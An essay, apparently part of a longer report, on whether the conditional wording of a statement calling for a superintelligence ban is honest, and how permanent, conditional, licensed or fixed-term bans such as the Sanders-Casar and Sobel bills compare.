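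It isn't enough to ask whether an advocate expects scientists to agree. She might be certain that control is impossible but still expect a mistaken consensus, and could then truthfully say that the condition might be met. But readers of the Statement will assume that its supporters are waiting for a correct consensus. Another advocate may have no opinion and just like how reasonable the condition sounds. Webber would judge her as harshly as someone who misleads, because she wants people to believe something without caring whether it is true.

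The test of acceptance must cover both of the Statement's conditions, scientific consensus and public buy-in. A citizen may refuse to support superintelligence even after scientists agree, because public buy-in is a separate requirement. She can vote against superintelligence and still pass the test if she would accept the result after losing. She fails only if she intends to keep the ban whatever scientists and the public decide.

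Where an advocate discloses her doubts about meeting the condition matters as much as what she discloses. Roman Yampolskiy and Anthony Aguirre have both argued at length in print that superintelligence is uncontrollable, but someone who signs a one-sentence statement on a website may have read neither. An advocate easily meets the standard of honesty if she mentions her doubts in the same speech or article in which she asks for the ban. She should also answer plainly when someone asks about them.

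The last question is whether the omission would change anyone's decision. A voter who wants superintelligence banned forever loses nothing by not knowing that the advocate privately expects that outcome. But if they knew, an elderly patient who supports a delay in the hope that a safe superintelligence will one day cure her might withdraw her support, and a legislator might decide not to pay for research on control. Researchers could test this with Powell's method by showing some people the Statement as it is and others a version that mentions the advocate's expectation, then comparing their decisions. Without such an experiment, the advocate's own guess is weak evidence, because she has an interest in believing that the omission is harmless.

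### Three kinds of advocate

An advocate who thinks superintelligence is about as likely as not to be controllable passes the first test. If she would also accept an end to the ban, the conditional wording matches her view, and calling the ban permanent would be less honest. But if research fails for decades, she should become more confident that control is impossible. If she then kept using the same wording without qualification, she would be suggesting more hope than she has.

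Someone who is nearly certain that control is impossible needs to do more. She can argue that the condition is sincere because she might be wrong, and would want the ban to end if scientists showed that she was. Similarly, the US Patent and Trademark Office doesn't normally require a working model of an invention, but it can ask for one from anybody who claims to have built a perpetual motion machine. The request is honest because everyone knows the examiners don't expect to see one.

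The public does not know what most advocates think about superintelligence, so an advocate who is nearly certain that the ban will never end misleads people unless she tells them so. If she stays silent because she wants them to expect the ban to end, she misleads them deliberately.

The conditional wording is least honest when it comes from someone who would oppose superintelligence even if it could be controlled. Suppose she thinks creating minds greater than our own is wrong, but asks only for proof of safety because that sounds more reasonable. Researchers might spend decades producing the proof, only for her to raise another objection, as whaling countries accused some of their opponents of doing. Even if she thinks control is very likely possible, her wording is misleading because it implies that she would accept superintelligence once it was proven safe.

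She can avoid this by saying that she opposes superintelligence in any case and regards the two conditions as the minimum anyone should demand. Nothing in the Statement rules out signing it on those terms. Her position is also better if she would accept a public decision to go ahead, because she would then just be an opponent who expects to vote no.

### When the signatories disagree

The Statement is an example of what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people accept the same result, and perhaps some modest reasons for it, without agreeing on fundamental principles (*Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, 1995). He had courts mainly in mind, but his Tanner Lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, extend the idea to democratic debate. He thinks such agreements promote stability and let people with different values show each other respect.

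Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, distinguishes agreements on abstract phrases, such as "freedom of speech", from agreements on particular practices. The Statement's signatories agree on a fairly definite practice for the present, which is that nobody should develop superintelligence, but they agree only on abstract phrases such as "broad scientific consensus" for when the ban should end. A safety researcher and an evangelical leader can both sign because neither has to say what should happen after scientists agree.

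This is a good defense of the signatories, who can make the same demand without agreeing on a forecast. It is less helpful to readers, who may not know how much the signatories have left open. Agreements that leave questions open are most useful when the people who made them can settle those questions later, as judges do when a new case comes up. The Statement leaves open whether the ban is temporary, and some people will want to know that before they decide to support it.

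A joint text can mislead even if none of its signatories does. One signatory might expect scientists to solve the control problem, while a second says in every interview that they never will, and a third preaches each week that superintelligence is wrong. Each has been open with her own audience. But a reader who sees only the text and the names may conclude that all three think the ban could end and would accept its ending, which is false of the second and third.

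Experienced readers know that joint statements are compromises, so they will conclude only that each signatory could accept the wording. They learn very little from the text about what anybody expects, so it can hardly mislead them. It is unknown how many people read joint statements this way. The stranger's impression is roughly right if most signatories believe that control is possible, but she has been badly misled if nearly all of them think it is impossible.

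Saul (2021), in *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, offers a way to assign responsibility for misleading statements. She describes an official who truthfully announces that confirmed COVID-19 rates are falling, without considering that people may not know about a shortage of tests. Saul calls this negligent misleading, because he doesn't intend to deceive but should have taken more care. She is more lenient with a member of the public who passes on a misleading graph, because ordinary people have less reason to know that they should check.

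By this standard, most of the 71,390 people who signed the Statement have done nothing wrong, even if the Statement misleads some readers. The Future of Life Institute has a greater responsibility because it works on AI risk professionally, controls the page and can ask signatories what they expect. It could prevent the misunderstanding by stating in one sentence that signatories disagree about whether the conditions will ever hold.

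Saul distinguishes negligence from cases in which other people misuse a careful statement. If a signatory explains her doubts to a journalist and an editor cuts them, she has not misled anyone. But Saul thinks experts sometimes have a duty to step in. After the 2020 US election, people misapplied a statistical test for election fraud to Joe Biden's vote totals, and the political scientist Walter Mebane, who had written about the test, published a correction. If newspapers regularly described the Statement as a call for a short pause, the institute would have a similar reason to correct them.

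The signatories are also part of the audience for the conditional wording. Someone who hopes for a safe superintelligence might sign because the condition reassures her that the ban could end. If the drafters had believed the ban would never end, and had chosen the wording to win her signature, she would have a stronger complaint than any outside critic.

### Honest hedging or concealment

One argument that the wording is honest is that experts' estimates of the danger differ so widely that a condition describes the state of knowledge better than "never" would. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark have also worked on methods that might satisfy the condition, which would be strange if they regarded it as a trick. The people who think control is impossible have argued so openly, under their own names. The institute also often leaves the conditions out of its publicity, and that would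 be odd if they were meant to disguise a permanent ban.

The argument that the wording conceals something starts with Aguirre, who had already written that companies were pursuing an uncontrollable kind of AI when his institute published the Statement, which suggests that control is possible. A few more words would have removed that suggestion. The institute's own poll indicated that a condition about safety would be popular. Aguirre's arguments appear in long documents, while the Statement is one sentence that tens of thousands of people have signed. If the drafters say they meant no harm, the experiments on paltering give a reason not to be satisfied, because people who mislead with true statements tend to think well of themselves.

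The evidence so far suggests that the signatories who have tried to solve the control problem were hedging honestly. Accusing the institute of deliberate concealment would require evidence of what its drafters intended, which neither Aguirre's opinion nor Kokotajlo's guess about a conciliatory clause provides. It is more plausible that the institute misled readers through negligence, because its leaders knew the arguments for impossibility and could have foreseen the question. But that charge would still require evidence that readers are likely to form a false belief.

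Several facts would help to decide between hedging and concealment.

| What to find out | Evidence of honest hedging | Evidence of concealment |
|---|---|---|
| What the drafters wrote to one another | They discussed how scientists might meet the condition, or how to accommodate people who disagreed | They expected that nobody could meet the condition and kept it to attract support |
| What the signatories expect | Many think control is possible and would accept an end to the ban | Nearly all think control is impossible, or would keep the ban regardless |
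| What readers believe | They already realize that the ban might never end | They expect it to end, and many would decide differently if they knew what its advocates expect |
| How advocates answer a direct question | They give the same plain answer to every audience | They avoid the question, or sound hopeful to some audiences and certain of failure to others |
| How advocates respond to progress on control | They judge it by the standard they announced | They raise the standard whenever researchers come close to it |

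Outsiders may never see the drafters' messages, and progress on control could take decades. But a journalist could ask the institute's leaders the question directly tomorrow, and a pollster could survey readers and signatories within a few weeks.

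## Choosing whether to call the ban permanent

An advocate who wants to be open about how long she expects the ban to last could ask for a permanent ban, keep the Statement's two conditions and add that she doubts anyone will meet them, or propose a different rule. Her choice will affect who supports her and what kind of law a legislature might pass. In September 2026, two American lawmakers introduced a superintelligence ban that they call permanent, which provides some evidence about these effects.

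### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. The Senate version is S. 5493. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill has two definitions of superintelligence. The first covers any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, so the bill would ban even a superintelligence that people could control. The second covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

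Other advanced AI (systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations) would face only a pause, which would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also need to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

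In their one-page summary, Sanders and Casar explain how the pause would end but list no condition, waiver or expiry date for the ban on superintelligence. Marcus also took the ban to be one that only an act of Congress could undo, but he wrote on the day of the announcement, almost three weeks before the sponsors introduced the bill. A one-page summary can omit exemptions, and an exemption for government laboratories, for example, would create something close to the monopoly that Dean Ball fears.

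The "permanent" ban could end sooner than the "temporary" pause. Congress could repeal the ban after the next election, while the pause would continue until the government had staffed a department. The Senate could prolong the pause for years by refusing to confirm the department's leaders, as could Congress by refusing to fund it. Politicians who disliked AI regulation enough to do this would probably try to repeal the pause too, but they might not have the votes.

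The sponsors also present the bill as a way to hold AI companies to their own promises, but the promises quoted by Bernie Sanders's Senate office were conditional. OpenAI, for instance, had said it would "halt further development" if it lacked safeguards and its technology went beyond what it could operate safely. A permanent ban would go further than any of these promises, because it would still apply after the companies had the safeguards.

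The ban also covers AI well short of superintelligence. In the libertarian magazine Reason, Del Schlangen points out that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which the bill defines as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The six listed include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to deceive humans, and to help people design biological weapons. Schlangen notes that the sponsors said in September that current models can hack into computers and automate research, so by their own account the bill would outlaw AI that companies already have.

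If the ban on these traits also has no end date, the department could never charter a system that had any of them. AI research assistants would then stay illegal for as long as the ban lasted, including those that might help people learn to control a superintelligence. An advocate who hopes the ban will one day be unnecessary therefore has a reason to object to this part of the bill, even if she is happy with the word "permanent".

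### How people reacted to open permanence

Gary Marcus was the most prominent critic to object to permanence itself. He had no complaint about a post by Sanders calling for a global pause, and he would consider a pause lasting "a number of years" while researchers worked on regulation and alignment. He preferred Anthony Aguirre's "high assurance" rule to a permanent ban.

But Marcus also thought that the sponsors were naive about how hard it is to measure AI abilities, that authoritarians could game the rules, and that the bill neglected present harms. These complaints would apply equally to a conditional ban with the same definitions, so if Sanders and Casar had written "until scientists agree", they would have answered only one of his objections.

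Other people who worry about superintelligence also didn't fully support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said the sponsors deserved credit but that "a more measured approach" was necessary. He didn't say which part he found excessive, and it could as easily have been the new Cabinet department or the prison terms of up to 20 years as the permanent ban.

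Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, and their statements suggest that a permanent ban can attract people who don't want it to be permanent. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who said that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Neither sounds as if he wants superintelligence banned forever. They may have reasoned that a later Congress can repeal any ban, or that this was the bill available to support.

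Someone who saw only the bill and its list of endorsements might conclude that Scholz had given up on superintelligence for good. Replacing "until" with "permanent" would clarify the law, but not what its supporters expect.

Even the sponsors defend the ban with arguments about control. According to the news site Narativ, Casar said it was necessary "so we never get to the place" where people can't shut machines down. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (December 2026), he said that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". If engineers built a dependable off switch, these arguments would no longer support the ban, but it would stay in effect.

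Casar has also described a conditional ban. In November, within two months of introducing an openly permanent ban in the House, he told an interviewer that he wanted a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement. In an explanation that Reason links to, he said the bill would apply "until we have better control on the situation" and might even win Republican votes. The bill's narrower subject may explain his hope for wider support better than the condition does.

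The bill has little chance of passing in the present Congress. Fortune attributes this to Republican control and to lawmakers' difficulty in agreeing on even modest AI rules. Donald Trump has said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. A president who holds that view would oppose either a permanent or a conditional ban, so the bill's failure would not show that the word "permanent" was the cause.

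### Alex Sobel's bill in Britain

A British bill takes a third approach by leaving duration out of its main prohibition. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September 2026 under a procedure that gives a backbencher a few minutes to argue for new legislation. It would outlaw developing, deploying or operating superintelligent AI, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The reported prohibition contains neither the word "permanent" nor a condition.

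An Act of Parliament normally stays in force until Parliament repeals it, and no Parliament can bind a later one. A plain prohibition like this would therefore be permanent in the same sense as the Sanders-Casar ban, but nobody would have to defend the word "permanent". It would also avoid the problem with the Statement's wording, because it wouldn't suggest that anyone expects the ban to end.

Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support it and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement. They included Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians and 15 former ministers. So a ban with no stated condition can attract support from several parties, though only about one in twenty members of the two houses signed the letter. The government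 replied that the bill was not the right approach. Parliament set the second reading for 13 November, but such bills rarely become law without government support.

### What the polls measure

The most widely quoted poll figure doesn't show whether the public prefers a permanent ban or a conditional one, because it combines the two. Before it launched the Statement, the Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults. The 64% who opposed developing superintelligence include both people who said nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable and people who said nobody should ever develop it. In the press release, Hardin gives only the total and describes the whole 64% as wanting to wait for scientific agreement, so a reader would mistake some supporters of a permanent ban for supporters of a conditional one.

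The split matters a great deal to an advocate choosing her words, but the 64% total doesn't show it. If 50 of the 64 percentage points were people who said "until", a campaign for a permanent ban would start with the firm support of only 14% of the public. If 50 were people who said "never", most of the people the Statement claims to represent would want a stronger ban than it proposes.

Max Tegmark's claim in the same release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence" is even weaker evidence of support for a ban. It seems to come from the finding that only 5% support the status quo of unregulated development. The other 95% would include people who want only some regulation and any who had no opinion.

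Later polling has mostly concerned AI in general. In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, Sanders cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good, 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate it, and 65% opposed new data centers in their community. None of these questions was about superintelligence, and a person can want stricter rules for chatbots without wanting any ban.

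A pollster could settle the question fairly cheaply by asking half of a sample whether they support a permanent ban and the other half whether they support one "until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe and controllable". With 1,000 people in each half, she could detect a difference of about five percentage points. If support were nearly the same, advocates would have much less to lose by saying "permanent". She could also ask the second group how long they expect the ban to last, which would show whether the conditional wording gives people false hope.

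### Reasons for saying "permanent"

One reason to call the ban "permanent" is that people cannot properly agree to it without knowing how long it is likely to last. A patient who is counting on a safe superintelligence to cure her might sign without realizing that the campaigner expects the ban never to end. Hearing it called permanent would prompt her to reconsider.

Calling the ban permanent could also mislead the patient. In the duration model, an advocate who sees a 30% chance that control is impossible could still give the ban an even chance of ending within about 17 years. If that advocate called the ban permanent, the patient might refuse to sign because of a forecast the advocate doesn't believe. A signer needs the advocate's actual estimate, so this argument supports saying "permanent" only when the advocate is close to certain that the ban will be.

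Campaigners' private messages could also be exposed. AI companies have lawyers and lobbyists with every reason to search for one in which a campaigner wrote that of course nobody would ever meet the condition. Such a message would do far more damage than the same remark in a speech. The land-sale experiment suggests that people who discover this kind of concealment are not very forgiving, even if nobody lied to them.

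An advocate who says "permanent" takes a different risk with people's trust. Suppose that in 2045 researchers find a convincing way to control superintelligence, and she decides the ban should end. People who joined her because they believed nobody should ever build superintelligence would have good reason to feel betrayed. This is unlikely to happen if she is 95% confident that control is impossible, but it easily could if she is only 30% confident, and then the conditional wording would serve her better.

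Finally, an openly permanent ban might produce a more honest argument about whether people want superintelligence. Under the Statement's wording, a senator who thinks superintelligence would be a disaster even if it were obedient can spend years discussing safety tests without stating that objection. Ball's stated preference for "ever" over "until" suggests that at least some critics would find an openly permanent ban easier to accept, or at least easier to argue with.

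The Sanders-Casar bill hasn't prompted much of that argument so far. Its critics have mainly discussed rivalry with China, the breadth of the bill's definitions and whether lawmakers should act on hypothetical dangers. They may get to the larger question later. But whether a controllable superintelligence would be good for people depends on who controlled it and what they used it for, and voters can support a ban now without settling that first.

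### Reasons for keeping a condition

Advocates can call a ban permanent without knowing whether superintelligence can be controlled, because the word can mean only that the law has no end date. Abolishing the death penalty is permanent in this sense, and nobody takes it as a prediction that no later parliament will bring it back. Still, to many advocates "permanent" seems to claim a certainty they lack, and some listeners will hear "forever". A careful advocate would therefore have to add that Congress could still repeal the ban, which takes about as many words as admitting her doubts about the consensus condition.

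Dividing the coalition is a more serious drawback. Yoshua Bengio, who wants a safe route to superintelligence, could hardly call for a permanent ban, and the Statement's conditions let him sign the same text as people who reject superintelligence altogether. But a coalition that depends on nobody asking how the ban ends may split as soon as a legislator has to write a bill. Advocates might prefer to find out who would support which version before they spend ten years campaigning on wording that their allies understand differently.

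Scholz's endorsement suggests the division might also be smaller than advocates fear. Someone who wants a twenty-year ban may accept a permanent one and plan to campaign for repeal later, especially if the alternative is no ban. People who hope to benefit from superintelligence in their lifetimes would be harder to persuade.

A permanent ban also gives companies less reason to work on control, which is partly why Marcus prefers a high bar. A company might spend billions trying to prove a superintelligence controllable if it could then sell it. Under a permanent ban, the same research would be worth something only if it eventually led Congress to change the law.

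The same incentive rewards companies for merely appearing to meet the standard, as the mining company in Wisconsin nearly did. If control is impossible, no honest research can meet the standard, so every dollar companies spend on trying will either be wasted or help them pass when they shouldn't. Someone who is nearly sure that control is impossible should therefore see the loss of this incentive as an advantage of a permanent ban, while someone who thinks control is difficult but achievable should see it as a large disadvantage, unless governments pay for the research instead.

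Some campaigners might also ask for a permanent ban as a bargaining position, expecting to settle for a long pause. That would mislead people in the opposite direction, because voters who believe in a permanent ban would be campaigning for something their own leaders planned to give up.

### Five possible wordings

Advocates have options besides "permanent" and the Statement's wording. The table lists five possible rules, each with a sentence that could express it.

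| Wording | Model sentence | Who decides when it ends | What happens if control is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | "No one may develop superintelligence." | The legislature, by repealing it | The ban continues until a legislature repeals it |
| Condition with the doubt disclosed | "We call for a ban on superintelligence, not lifted before scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Some of us doubt that this will ever happen." | Whoever the eventual law names to judge the conditions | The ban continues unless scientists make a mistake or a legislature repeals it |
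| License at a stated risk level | "No one may develop superintelligence without a license, and the regulator may grant licenses only while the total chance of losing control of any licensed system this century stays below one in a million." | A regulator | Any license would be a mistake |
| Fixed term with renewal | "No one may develop superintelligence before 1 January 2047. The legislature may renew this ban for ten years at a time." | The legislature, at each deadline | The ban ends the first time a renewal fails |
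| Condition plus a rule for impossibility | "The ban ends only if scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. If an official panel finds that nobody can control it, the legislature must vote within a year on making the ban permanent." | A scientific panel and the public, then the legislature | The legislature has to face the question openly |

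The main risks of a permanent ban are political. Because the ban has no official test for lifting it, legislators can argue for repeal by citing jobs or a foreign rival, without addressing whether superintelligence can be controlled. Wisconsin's repeal suggests, though, that a condition offers only weak protection against this. The other risk is that researchers solve the control problem but politicians are too frightened or too busy to reopen the question.

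The smallest change to the Statement would be to admit doubt about the condition by adding "Some of us doubt that this will ever happen." That is true of its signatories whether or not control is possible, and Bengio and Roman Yampolskiy could both accept it. It doesn't show how many signatories have doubts, but the Future of Life Institute could ask them and publish the answer. However, the institute could easily leave the sentence out of its publicity, which often omits even the conditions. Opponents would also quote the doubt by itself as a confession.

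The extra sentence would have no legal force in a statute, which would also need to say who decides whether the condition has been met. One published design, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, leaves that decision to governments instead of scientists. It would halt development until the main dangers had been dealt with, under an Executive Council that begins with only the United States and China. The design keeps the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. But those two governments would have the most to gain from superintelligence, and they could agree to relax the rules without a scientific consensus.

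The ban might even end without an announcement. The agreement would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22, but the council could change both limits. A series of small increases could end the ban in practice before its condition was met. Leaving the limits unchanged would also weaken the ban, because better algorithms get more capability from the same computing power. If training efficiency tripled every year, a run of 10^24 operations five years from now would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10^26 today. The agreement would restrict research on algorithms partly to prevent this, but the council would still have to keep lowering the limits to offset any progress that occurred anyway. A disagreement between the United States and China could stop it from doing so.

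A license avoids arguments about what counts as consensus, but somebody has to choose the maximum acceptable risk. Tegmark's comparison with nuclear reactors suggests a limit of one accident in 10,000 years. For a single superintelligence running for a century, that comes to a 1% chance of losing control. For ten of them, it is almost 10% if the risks are independent. A meltdown contaminates a region, but losing control of a superintelligence might kill everyone, so the limit would have to be far lower and cover all licensed systems together. The model sentence sets such a limit, but nobody currently knows how to estimate a risk that small for a machine that hasn't been built.

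The regulator would also make mistakes, and how much they matter depends on how many of the submitted designs are controllable. Suppose it wrongly approves 2% of uncontrollable designs and correctly approves 80% of controllable ones. If companies submit 1,000 designs and 950 are uncontrollable, it will approve 19 of the uncontrollable designs and 40 of the 50 controllable ones, so about a third of the licensed systems will be uncontrollable. If only 300 of the 1,000 are uncontrollable, the share falls to about 1%. Companies could also resubmit rejected designs. If each review is independent, an uncontrollable design with a 2% chance of approval each time has an 18% chance of being approved within ten attempts.

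Licensing therefore suits advocates who believe that most serious designs could be made controllable. It also suits systems well below superintelligence, with which regulators would have some experience. Sanders and Casar propose something like it for advanced AI, though a charter from their new department would not depend on a stated level of risk.

A fixed term is the easiest of the five to explain, because everyone can see the date. The AI Futures Project's plan to postpone superintelligence until 2040 has this advantage. But a fixed-term ban ends unless legislators renew it, whereas a permanent ban stays in force if they do nothing. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. If a superintelligence ban came up for renewal every ten years and had a 90% chance of surviving each vote, it would have about a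 59% chance of surviving five votes. That is roughly equivalent to the 1% yearly rate of repeal in the duration model, but the odds of renewal could easily be lower in a bitterly divided legislature.

The deadline would also fall at an arbitrary moment. A ban might expire during a war or an arms race, or a month before researchers discovered that their control method didn't work. Legislators could reduce this danger by letting the ban continue automatically unless they voted to end it. That would make it a permanent ban with a scheduled debate, which might appeal to people who want an openly permanent law but worry that nobody would review it.

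Unlike the Statement, the last wording provides for a finding that control is impossible. Supporters would know from the start that the ban might become permanent and how that would happen. The wording would also prevent a legislature from keeping a condition in law for decades after scientists had agreed that nobody could meet it.

The panel would need a precise question. To make a finding of impossibility, it should have to conclude that no method, however slow or expensive, could make the risk acceptably low. A theorem that no test works on every program would not justify that conclusion, nor would a forecast that companies will fail while racing each other. In case the panel is wrong, legislators could require it to review its finding every ten years and keep a modest research program open.

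More likely, the panel would never reach a verdict. In the duration model, someone who starts out 30% sure that control is impossible would need about 61 years of failed research to become 90% sure. A proof could persuade her much sooner, but without one the ban would remain conditional for two generations. The panel could publish its estimate every few years, so voters would at least know whether the condition was becoming more or less likely to be met.

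The best wording also depends on what the advocate is writing. Someone speaking only for herself can give her own estimate, and if she is nearly sure that control is impossible, the plainest way to say so is to ask for a permanent ban. Someone drafting a joint statement needs wording that people with very different estimates can honestly sign, which favors stating a condition and disclosing doubts about whether it can be met. A legislator drafting a bill has less need to describe anyone's expectations, because the law will work the same way whatever its supporters believe. She has to decide what happens if nobody acts, and of the five wordings, a ban that stays in force unless a later legislature votes to end it is the least likely to lapse by accident.
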